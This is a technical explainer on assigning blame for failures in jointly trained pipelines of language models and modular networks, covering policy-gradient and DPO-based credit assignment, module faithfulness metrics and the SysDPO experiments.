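# Assigning blame for failures in pipelines of jointly trained language models

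## Pipelines, joint training and four meanings of blame

A pipeline of language models is a system in which several models pass outputs to one another and only the last output reaches the user. A chatbot that writes captions for an image generator is a small pipeline, and so is a coding tool in which one model drafts a change and another reviews it. Each model is a component, which many papers call an agent. If one model fills two places under different role prompts, each prompted copy counts as a component. Some pipelines are much larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained the coordinating model of its Kimi K2.5 system to start up to 100 sub-agents.

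The smallest interesting case has two components, a planner and a solver. A user asks a question $x$. The planner reads it and writes a message $m$, perhaps a list of steps. The solver reads $x$ and $m$ and writes the answer $y$. The user sees only $y$, so $m$ is an intermediate message.

Developers often can't train the planner and the solver separately because they have no examples of each component doing its own job well. People rate the final answers, or a program checks them, but nobody has marked thousands of planner messages as good or bad. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to this gap in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, and add that training components in isolation does not teach them to work together. Joint training instead updates several components together, using a score or preference for the final output. It needs no description of what the planner should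 write, but without one it is harder to decide which component was at fault when the system fails.

### Why the gradient stops at the message

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation. The algorithm works backwards through the network from the error in the output, computing how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that backpropagation alone is enough only when the error is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights.

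Text between two models breaks that condition. The planner computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling program then picks one at random. The solver converts the chosen tokens back into numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between models, calls this conversion to text and back the language bottleneck. A slight change in the planner's weights shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the chosen token either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so there is no slope to follow from the solver's error back to the planner.

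One solution is to replace the text that agents exchange with key-value caches, the arrays of numbers that a language model stores as it processes text. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this so that a gradient can in principle cross from one agent to the next. However, a person cannot read a cache as they could read a message, which makes failures harder to explain.

The more common way out keeps the text and estimates the gradient from samples. Write $p_\phi(m \mid x)$ for the probability that the planner, with weights $\phi$, writes message $m$, and $p_\psi(y \mid x, m)$ for the probability that the solver, with weights $\psi$, then writes answer $y$. The probability of the whole run is the product of the two. Let $R$ be the reward for the final answer, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim is to raise the expected reward

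$$J = \sum_{m,y} p_\phi(m \mid x)\, p_\psi(y \mid x, m)\, R(x, y).$$

The derivation that Schulman and colleagues give rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the solver's term does not contain the planner's weights, so it drops out of the planner's gradient. The same happens the other way round. What remains is one update for each component:

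$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m \mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(y \mid x, m)\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient update, or REINFORCE. Each component makes its own output more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, and needs no access to the other component's weights. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that if agents each follow this rule separately and all learn at the same time, they take exactly the same steps as a central controller doing gradient ascent on the team's reward.

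### One reward for everybody

Both formulas use the same $R$, a shared reward that scores the whole run and is given unchanged to every component. The update therefore makes a muddled plan more likely if the solver reaches the right answer anyway, and a good plan less likely if the solver botches it. These errors largely average out over many runs, because good plans precede right answers more often than bad ones do, but only while the solver uses the plan. If the solver ignores the message $m$ entirely, the reward is unrelated to $m$ and the planner's expected update is zero.

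Sometimes the signal is a comparison instead of a score. A preference pair consists of an input, an output that a judge preferred and an output that the judge rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. As Wang and colleagues note, the judge in a pipeline normally sees only final outputs, so nobody has compared the intermediate messages that led to them. When Wang and colleagues include these messages in their training data, each message takes the label of its run, so the worse of two messages can be labelled as preferred.

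Most of the recent work on training language-model teams uses a variant of the policy gradient called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a single model. A raw reward makes a noisy training signal, and subtracting a typical reward from it reduces the noise without biasing the gradient. GRPO gets the typical reward by running the same question $G$ times. Run $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

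$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and this number takes the place of $R$ in the update for every token of the run. (The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy.) Suppose four runs produce one right answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful run gets +1.73 and each failed run −0.58.

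Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, write out the extension to several models, in which every output of every agent in a run gets the same advantage. They also found that when a coordinator calls some agents more often than others, an agent's average reward can be far from the group's, and its updates can become extremely large. They therefore compute each agent's advantage using the mean and standard deviation of rewards over the steps at which that agent was active. This made training much steadier and improved results on search and mathematics tasks. However, it corrects the size of the updates without determining which agent deserved them. In a pipeline where the planner and the solver each write once per run, it changes nothing, because both have the same mean and standard deviation.

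Giving every action in a run the same score is less informative the longer the run is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the example of a wrong tool call at the third turn that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

### Four questions in one

"Who is to blame?" sounds like one question. An invented failure, small enough to see whole, shows that it is at least four.

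A teacher needs 100 pens, and a shop sells them in packs of 12. How many packs should she buy? The planner writes, "Divide 100 by 12 and round to the nearest whole number." The solver answers 8, but she needs 9, because 8 packs would leave her four pens short.

By the standard of each model's role, the planner is to blame, because its job was to give a correct method and it gave an incorrect one, which the solver carried out faithfully. But this verdict depends on how the roles are defined. If the solver's job includes checking the plan, the blame moves to the solver. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to its collection of failed runs. When one agent invents a fact and a later verifier fails in its duty to catch it, the paper blames the verifier, because until then the run could still recover. Roles can also distinguish failures that look alike.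 *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes two runs that both went round in circles. In one, the planner was at fault for persisting with an approach that had already failed. In the other, the planner had changed strategy sensibly and the executor was at fault.

Blame can mean that a component's output changed the result. To test for this, a developer corrects the plan to "round up" and runs the solver again. Suppose it still answers 8, because it takes the numbers and the operation from a plan but rounds the way it usually does. Then the planner's mistake was real but made no difference, and the solver's output determined the result. Replacing the last component's output with a correct answer always ends the failure, so a developer who applies this test carelessly will blame the last component every time. Researchers therefore usually look for the decisive error, which *DCFA* (2026)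 defines as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure and distinguishes from a list of everything that went wrong. In the pens run, the solver made the decisive error.

Even a careful version of this test has no single answer until someone specifies what replaces the message and how the rest of the run proceeds, because, as Zhang points out, the message's effect depends on both. Zhang also warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one quantity called credit. Text logs cannot always show whether an action helped or harmed, since Zhang constructs two situations that produce identical logs even though an action helps in one and harms in the other.

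One meaning of blame concerns how much each component contributes on average over many runs. A single failure is almost no evidence about this. The planner was at fault in the pens run, but it may still raise the system's success rate a great deal, because the solver may be unable to handle long problems without a plan. Training needs averages of this kind, but investigating an accident requires the facts of the run in which it happened.

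For the pens failure, the developer should probably retrain both the planner and the solver. If only the planner were retrained, it would write "round up", but the solver would still round in its usual way. Training only the solver to follow instructions more closely would make it carry out a bad instruction.

Systems built before pipelines of language models already showed a gap between finding an error and choosing a repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied an image-captioning system with three components: a detector that listed words for objects in the picture, a language model that made sentences from the words, and a reranker that picked the best sentence. One caption described a blender on top of a cake, but the picture had no blender. The detector had listed the blender, though with a low score, the language model had written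 an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen it. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which retells the case, finds no clear boundaries of responsibility between the components and asks which one a team with a limited budget should improve first.

To answer that, Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output by hand, then fed the correction back into the system and let it continue. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the 1,000 images had satisfactory captions. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting either of the other two, although the designers had expected the detector to matter most. Some corrections did harm. When workers fixed only the detector's list of activities, satisfactory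 captions fell slightly, to 57.1%, because the language model could not always make a sensible sentence from the corrected words.

People who agree on the facts of a run can still disagree about blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three expert annotators with complete records of agent runs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. For example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. A written standard for each role would remove some, but not all, of this disagreement.

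### When both components change at once

The captioning components were trained separately, each for a stated job. Joint training adds a further difficulty, which a table of invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a developer trains a planner and a solver together, keeps the untrained versions, and measures the success rate of all four pairings of a planner with a solver.

| Invented success rates | Untrained solver | Trained solver |
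|---|---|---|
| **Untrained planner** | 40% | 35% |
| **Trained planner** | 30% | 90% |

Training both components raises success from 40% to 90%, but replacing only the planner or only the solver with its trained version lowers success below 40%. The components have co-adapted, meaning that each works well only with the partner it was trained with. The trained planner may, for example, write in a shorthand that the old solver misreads, and the trained solver may do poorly with ordinary prose. A developer who tested either trained component in the old system would conclude that training had damaged it.

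A real system may not behave this way. In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so those repairs were nearly independent. Wang and colleagues trained a language model and an image generator together, and also trained each with the other frozen. Training either one alone brought some improvement. But this experiment differs from the one in the table, because a component trained with a frozen partner learns to work with that partner, which a component taken out of a jointly trained pair has not done.

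The table also shows how a team can get stuck. From either 40% or 90%, replacing only one component makes the result worse. Peshkin and colleagues analyse a game with the same structure. The first agent can take a safe reward of 5, or open a branch that gives 10 if both agents then make the same choice and −10 if they do not. While the second agent chooses more or less at random, the first does best to take the safe reward, and the second then gains nothing by settling on a choice. Neither can improve the result alone, and gradient training can get stuck there.

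Does training on final outputs leave each component with a checkable role? The 90% figure doesn't settle this, because it is compatible with two different kinds of planner. One writes clearer plans than before, and its role is checkable because an engineer can mark each plan right or wrong without looking at the final answer. The other writes shorthand that happens to make the trained solver succeed, and an engineer has no standard for judging it. The shared reward is the same in both cases.

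## Neural module networks: named parts trained only on final answers

Researchers tested whether training on final answers produces readable roles years before they joined language models into pipelines. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced a system that answers questions about pictures. For each question, it assembles a new network from small reusable neural networks called modules, each named for a job. The modules are not language models, and these systems are now mainly of historical interest. But the modules' roles are unusually easy to check, because a module's output is typically a heatmap or a set of probabilities that a person can compare with the job in its name.

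### From a question to a program

One of the 2015 examples is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A grammar parser turns the question into a program:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

One `attend` module makes a heatmap of the red shapes and another makes one of the circles. The `re-attend` module shifts the second heatmap upwards, `combine` keeps the regions that are active in both, and `measure` turns the result into a yes or no answer. Every question about red things uses the same `attend[red]` module, with the same weights.

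The training data consist of pictures, questions and answers, with no labels for the heatmaps. Because the heatmaps passed between modules are arrays of numbers, backpropagation can carry the error in the answer back through every module. Each module therefore gets its own gradient, unlike language models that exchange text, so noise from a shared reward cannot explain what later went wrong with the modules' roles.

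Andreas and colleagues call the module labels "a notational convenience". Nothing in the starting weights makes the `cat` module respond to cats or makes `combine[and]` compute an intersection. They expected training to produce these behaviours because each module has to work in many questions. On SHAPES, a set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the system got 90.6% right, compared with 65.3% for an earlier kind of network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. From example heatmaps, they concluded that joint training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules", but they did not count how often each module was right.

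Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced the parser with a network that learns to write the program. Their modules include `find`, which locates objects, `relocate`, which moves attention from one place to another, and `filter`, which narrows a selection. Choosing a program is a discrete step, so they trained the program-writing network with the policy gradient and the modules with backpropagation. First training the network to imitate programs from hand-written rules raised accuracy on CLEVR, a large set of questions about rendered 3D objects, from 69.0% to 83.7%.

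Hu and colleagues did not restrict what a module could learn to do. In one of their examples, a `find` module that should have looked for a red metal thing also responded to the word "right", which belonged to a later step. They suggest this helped the search, because if a later module will look to the right of the object, the object is probably in the left half of the picture.

### Marking the modules one by one

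In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) replaced inspection with systematic scoring. They call a network module-wise faithful if each module has learned its intended operation. To judge this, they compare each module's outputs with those a person would expect. They supply the correct program during scoring so that parsing errors don't count against the modules.

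Their visual system works on NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two pictures. It builds on LXMERT, a pretrained network for pictures and text. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per picture, and modules such as `find` and `filter` give each box a probability. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the boxes from `find[dogs]`, counts those that remain after `filter[black]`, and compares the two numbers.

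Experts drew the correct boxes for each `find`, `filter`, `relocate` and `with-relation` step in 536 examples. A module selects the boxes to which it assigns a probability above 0.5. A selected box is right if its overlap with an expert's box is more than half the area that the two cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score, F1, combines them on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector doesn't always propose a suitable box, so the best attainable score is 0.89.

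The textual system answers questions from DROP, which require counting, comparing or calculating from a passage. Its modules spread probability over the words of the passage, and the test set has 215 questions with the correct spans marked for each module. With $p_j$ as the probability that a module gives to word $j$, and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ as the correct spans, the score is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j.$$

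Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms and one correct span, a module that puts half its probability on that span scores 0.69, and a module that puts 1% there scores 4.6.

The visual system with the most flexible counting module answered 71.2% of examples correctly, close to the 71.7% for LXMERT alone. Its faithfulness score was 0.11. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` produced the correct number, three. Subramanian and colleagues point out that when such a system gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which module caused the error.

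### How one module takes over another's job

In the program `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, the flexible counter receives the probabilities from `filter`, but it also receives visual features of the boxes and has trainable layers of its own, so it can learn to recognise black dogs by itself. Once it does, the answer no longer depends much on `find` and `filter`, and the error in the answer provides little signal for training them.

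An early module can also perform a later module's step. LXMERT's representation of a word contains information about the rest of the sentence, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may include the colour. The `find[car]` module may then select only red cars, leaving nothing for `filter[red]` to remove. In another example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama was eating.

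A more basic problem is that correct answers can be compatible with several meanings for the parts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review systems in which a neural network reads concepts from an input and a fixed logical rule computes the answer from them. They call it a reasoning shortcut when such a system gets the answers right with wrong concepts. Suppose the network reads two handwritten bits and the rule reports whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer every time, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

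If the rule adds the two bits instead, and the same network reads each bit separately, the swap produces wrong sums, so only the correct reading fits the answers. Whether final answers are enough to fix the roles therefore depends partly on the task. Marconato and colleagues add that there can be far more shortcuts when the system learns the rule as well as the concepts. Module networks are closer to this case, since many of their later modules are also trainable.

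### What the remedies changed and cost

Subramanian and colleagues first limited what the counter could do. Their simplest version only adds up the probabilities it receives, so it can't detect dogs itself. This raised faithfulness but lowered accuracy. Plain addition counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A graph-based counter with fewer than 300 parameters handled such cases better and recovered some of the accuracy. Neither counter checks whether the boxes are the right ones, so three wrong boxes can still produce a count of three.

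They then restricted each module's input by hiding from LXMERT all words outside the module's assigned part of the sentence. Separately, they supervised module outputs by pretraining `find` and `filter` on labelled boxes from another dataset.

| Visual system | Answer accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-based counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
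| Graph-based counter, restricted words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-based counter, supervised pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-based counter, both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version had a much higher faithfulness score but was 2.5 percentage points less accurate, and its faithfulness was still far below the attainable 0.89. Across the paper's four ways of scoring faithfulness, the flexible version gets between 0.11 and 0.39 and the best version between 0.38 and 0.62, with the best version scoring higher under all four. Modules also did worse on rare objects. In the same kind of system, `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

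In the textual system, supervising some modules' outputs improved the faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a version without annotated programs, removing a module that read answers straight from the passage improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The researchers argue that modules for sorting and comparing are crucial, because without them `find` has to pick out the longest touchdown instead of finding all touchdowns. The scores support this less clearly, since the system without these modules had a faithfulness score of 8.4, worse than the supervised system's 6.5 but better than the unsupervised system's 11.2.

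Supervision thus did little or no harm to answers in these experiments, but somebody has to produce the labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a digit-sum task in which one labelled image per digit is enough to settle what each digit means. But Marconato and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible network can fit all the labelled combinations of concepts and still misread the others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination.

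It is less clear that faithful modules work better on new problems. When Subramanian and colleagues trained the textual system on questions about maximums and tested it on minimums, with similar changes for comparisons, supervising module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. On three visual tests with longer or newly combined programs, however, faithful systems did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes another module network that failed on new combinations of familiar operations even when given the correct programs. Its modules may have co-adapted to the arrangements used in training.

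### Idle modules and shared jobs

Nobody knows the ideal division of labour for real pictures, so *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) uses artificial data for which it is known. Each example comes with a label identifying which of $R$ rules produces the answer. A typical rule multiplies two numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. The system has $R$ modules that work in parallel rather than in a chain, and its final output is an average of theirs, weighted by how active each module is. Under perfect specialisation, a different module handles each rule.

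Mittal and colleagues measure two kinds of failure. Collapse means that the system underuses some of its modules. If all rules are equally common and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the activity, the measure for the least-used module is

$$C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

A companion measure covers underuse across all modules. Poor specialisation means that a module's activity has little to do with the rule. One measure of it, inverse mutual information, is

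$$S = 1 - \frac{I(\text{module};\text{rule})}{\log R},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. Another measure, alignment, is the distance between the actual pattern of activity and the nearest pattern with exactly one module per rule. The third, adaptation, tests whether the modules' shares of the work follow changes in how common the rules are. Low values are good on all of them.

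Collapse and poor specialisation can occur separately, as three invented systems with four modules and four rules show.

| Invented system | Collapse of least-used module | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module does a quarter of the work on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module idle, another covering two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

Every module in the middle system is active, but the modules have no distinct roles. An engineer who checked only for activity would miss this.

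Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Modular systems trained end to end showed collapse and weak specialisation, and both got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting only the rule label decide which modules were active helped slightly. A system wired by hand to give each rule its own module performed best in most comparisons.

The trained systems could in principle have found the same solution, since Mittal and colleagues show that a modular system with enough capacity can represent it. Every training step used fresh data, so a shortage of examples was not the cause. However, Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings, and better-tuned systems might specialise more. Weak specialisation reduced these systems' performance, especially when there were many rules, whereas the flexible counter stayed accurate even when the modules around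 it performed poorly. With few rules, a single network without modules sometimes did as well or better.

### From blank modules to pretrained models

Swapping the labels `cat` and `dog` throughout the 2015 system before training would not change anything it computes. Changing a language model's role prompt from "planner" to "critic", however, changes what it writes even before joint training, because pretraining has already given those words a meaning. Teams trained without assigned roles do not start with behavior shaped by role names.

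Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to partly replace labelled concepts, since a model that matches huge numbers of images with captions probably has to separate colour from shape. But they also cite Stein and colleagues' finding that language models prompted to write concepts and programs for a task can use badly grounded symbols and still reach high accuracy. Pretraining also did not keep the modules of Subramanian and colleagues to their intended functions. LXMERT was pretrained, but `find` and `filter` began with no functions of their own, and LXMERT gave them information about the whole sentence, which helped them perform each other's functions.

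The mechanism behind the flexible counter does apply to pipelines of language models. A solver that reads the user's question as well as the planner's message resembles a counter that can see the picture, and a language model is far more capable than any of these counters. A role prompt initially gives the planner a sensible job, but a reward for correct answers does not require the solver to keep using the plan. Shrinking the solver until it can't answer alone would defeat the purpose of using a language model. Developers can still hide part of the input from the solver, or pay people to grade the planner's messages.

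## A language model and an image generator trained on preferences over the final images

The flexible counter could bypass the other modules because it had access to the picture. An image generator that works behind a chatbot cannot bypass the chatbot, because it receives only a caption, not the user's request. The captions are the only route from the request to the images, so if training on final results produces readable roles anywhere, it should do so here. Wang and colleagues trained such a pipeline with SysDPO, which extends direct preference optimisation from one model to several.

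Their opening example uses GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E. A user asked for three images of a cat getting angrier. GPT-4 wrote reasonable captions for a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat, and DALL-E drew each one accurately, but the images did not show a clear progression.

### Preference training for one model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model of how a judge chooses between two outputs. Each output $y$ for an input $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The judge prefers $y^w$ to $y^l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when the reward of $y^w$ is higher by 2.

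Training should raise the reward while keeping the model close to the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy from before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this limit. The reward is accurate only for outputs similar to those that judges compared, and an unrestrained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit, and the best trade-off has an exact formula:

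$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both outputs in a pair have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to fit the judge's choices directly, by minimising

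$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

### From one model to a pipeline

Wang and colleagues represent a pipeline as a directed graph without loops. Its nodes are the input and everything that the components produce, and arrows run to each output from the data that went into it. The probability of a whole run is then a product with one factor for each output. For a request $x$, three captions $m = (m_1, m_2, m_3)$ and three images $y = (y_1, y_2, y_3)$, it is

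$$p_\theta(m, y \mid x) = p_\phi(m \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{3} p_\psi(y_i \mid m_i),$$

where $\phi$ are the language model's weights and $\psi$ the image generator's.

The SysDPO-Direct variant replaces the probability of the output in the DPO loss with this probability of the whole run. It needs data that include the captions from both the preferred and the rejected run. The image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, and its exact probability for an image is not available. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the loss, which they calculate from the generator's errors in predicting the noise in an image.

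SysDPO-Sampling works with ordinary preference data that contain only inputs and final outputs. It adds up all the ways in which the pipeline could have reached an output:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_m p_\phi(m \mid x)\, p_\psi(y \mid x, m).$$

The full sum covers far too many possible messages to compute, so the method uses a few that the first model writes during training. The method also needs better probabilities for the final output than a diffusion model provides, so Wang and colleagues used it only for pipelines made entirely of language models.

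### What joint training achieved

For the image experiment, Wang and colleagues used an automatic scorer that rates pictures from 0 to 1 on 40 attributes, such as brightness and coldness. GPT-4 wrote requests for image sequences in which one attribute increases. Llama-3-8B wrote the captions, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew four sequences of three images for each request. If the images have attribute scores $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the sequence gets

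$$q = a_3 - a_1 - \left|a_2 - \frac{a_1 + a_3}{2}\right|,$$

which is high if the attribute rises a lot and the middle image lies halfway. Comparing the four sequences two at a time gives six preference pairs per request, and the dataset has 6,000 pairs. For training, Wang and colleagues switched to the cheaper Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Language model and image generator | Average $q$ | Images in the right order |
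|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Before training, best of four runs | 0.16 | 67% |
| Only the image generator trained | −0.03 | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both trained | 0.25 | 73% |

A random ordering of three images would be correct one time in six, so the untrained system's 32% was better than chance but poor. Picking the best of four untrained runs more than doubled that rate, so many of the failures came from chance variation between runs. The improvement from training is large, but the same scorer produced the training labels and the test results, so the models may have learned some of its quirks. The comparison may also mix two image generators, because an earlier version of the paper attributes the 32% to Llama-3-8B with SDXL.

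Training the language model alone brought most of the gain, but bad captions may not have caused most of the failures. In one failure before training, the user wanted images of a lake with increasing ice. The captions described a lake with no ice, the same lake with a thin layer of ice, and the lake completely frozen, but the first two images showed no clear increase. Judged by each component's role, the image generator was at fault. Training the language model can still fix such a failure if the model learns to write captions that lead the generator to draw more distinct images.

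After training, a similar request led to a smooth sequence of images, although the captions look worse when read alone. The second caption described autumn weather and specified, "There should be no ice yet", so a person grading only the captions would find no increase in ice between the first and the second. Wang and colleagues chose these two examples as illustrations, and they can't establish a trend, but they show one case in which better images came from captions that followed the request less closely.

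The second experiment joined two copies of a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The first copy drafted an answer, and the second received the question and the draft and wrote the final answer. GPT-4-turbo compared the final answers on 193 test instructions with the preferred answers in the dataset and with the untrained pipeline's answers.

| Two language models | Wins against the dataset's answers | Wins against the untrained pipeline |
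|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | – |
| Each trained separately with DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| Only the first trained in the pipeline | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Only the second trained in the pipeline | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both trained in the pipeline | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Joint training again came first, but in one comparison it beat training only the second model by 1.7 percentage points, or about three of the 193 instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second model matters more because it writes the final answer and sees the question as well as the draft. The drafts can be checked without the final answers. For example, one draft about a restaurant changed the price range from £20–25 to £18–22, which anyone can mark as wrong. But the published results cover only final answers, so they don't show whether training made the drafts more accurate.

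### One weight for both components

The gradient of the Direct loss shows how a preference between two runs reaches each component. Write $h$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$. It is a sum of two parts, $h = h_{\text{captions}} + h_{\text{images}}$, where

$$h_{\text{captions}} = \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(m^w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(m^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(m^l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(m^l \mid x)}$$

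and $h_{\text{images}}$ is the corresponding expression for the image generator. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(h)$ is $-\sigma(-h)$, and only one part of $h$ contains each component's weights. The gradients are therefore

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-h)\,\big(\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m^w \mid x) - \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m^l \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$\nabla_\psi L = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-h) \sum_i \big(\nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(y^w_i \mid m^w_i) - \nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(y^l_i \mid m^l_i)\big)\Big].$$

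The gradients for both components contain the same scalar weight $\sigma(-h)$, whichever component caused the preference. Rafailov and colleagues explain that for a single model, this weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In a pipeline, it depends on how well the two components together rank the pair. The same is true of the upper bound for diffusion models, because it also puts both components' terms inside one $\sigma$.

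Suppose two runs for the icy lake have equally good captions. In the first, the images get ice scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so $q = 0.8$. In the second, the generator draws too much ice in the first image and the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so $q = -0.1$ and the first run is preferred. At the start of training both models equal their reference models, so $h = 0$ and both updates have a weight of 0.5. The image generator's update rightly corrects it, but the language model's update makes it less likely to write the second set of captions, which had nothing wrong with them.

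Later in training, the language model may have memorised which captions won, so that $h_{\text{captions}} = 2$ while $h_{\text{images}} = 0$. The shared weight then falls to 0.12 for both components, and the image generator receives little correction for its own mistake because the language model already fits the preference.

Undeserved updates that come from luck average out, but only over many comparisons. If neither set of captions tends to produce better images, each should win about half of its comparisons with the other, and at the start of training the opposite updates cancel. If the language model has drifted towards one set by chance, the comparisons that this set loses get more weight than those it wins, which pushes the model back. However, each image sequence in the dataset appears in three of the six pairs for its request, so one very unlucky drawing can count against its captions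 three times.

Systematic weaknesses of the other component do not average out. If the generator often draws ice when a caption contains the words "no ice", those captions will lose more than half of their comparisons, and the language model will learn to avoid them. Avoiding them helps the pipeline as long as the generator has this weakness. SDXL drew the images in the training data, so the winning captions were those that suited SDXL, even though the language model trained alongside Stable Diffusion 1.5.

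The Sampling variant assigns credit more precisely. It scores the preferred and the rejected answer against the same sampled messages $m_1, \dots, m_K$. Let $\rho^w_k$ be the share that message $m_k$ contributes to the sum for the preferred answer, and $\rho^l_k$ its share for the rejected answer. Differentiating the loss gives the first model an update proportional to

$$\sigma(-h) \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\rho^w_k - \rho^l_k)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m_k \mid x).$$

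A message becomes more likely if it favours the preferred answer more than the other messages do. If all the messages favour it equally, the update is zero for that pair, not just on average across pairs. With a single sampled message, both shares are 1 and the first model learns nothing. Wang and colleagues sampled two messages in their main experiment and found that using more did not help.

### What the ideal solution implies about messages

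Wang and colleagues also ask what their method would achieve with perfect training. They call a system $\beta$-perfectly aligned if its output probabilities match the judge's preferences:

$$\left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{\text{pref}(y \succ y' \mid x)}{\text{pref}(y' \succ y \mid x)}.$$

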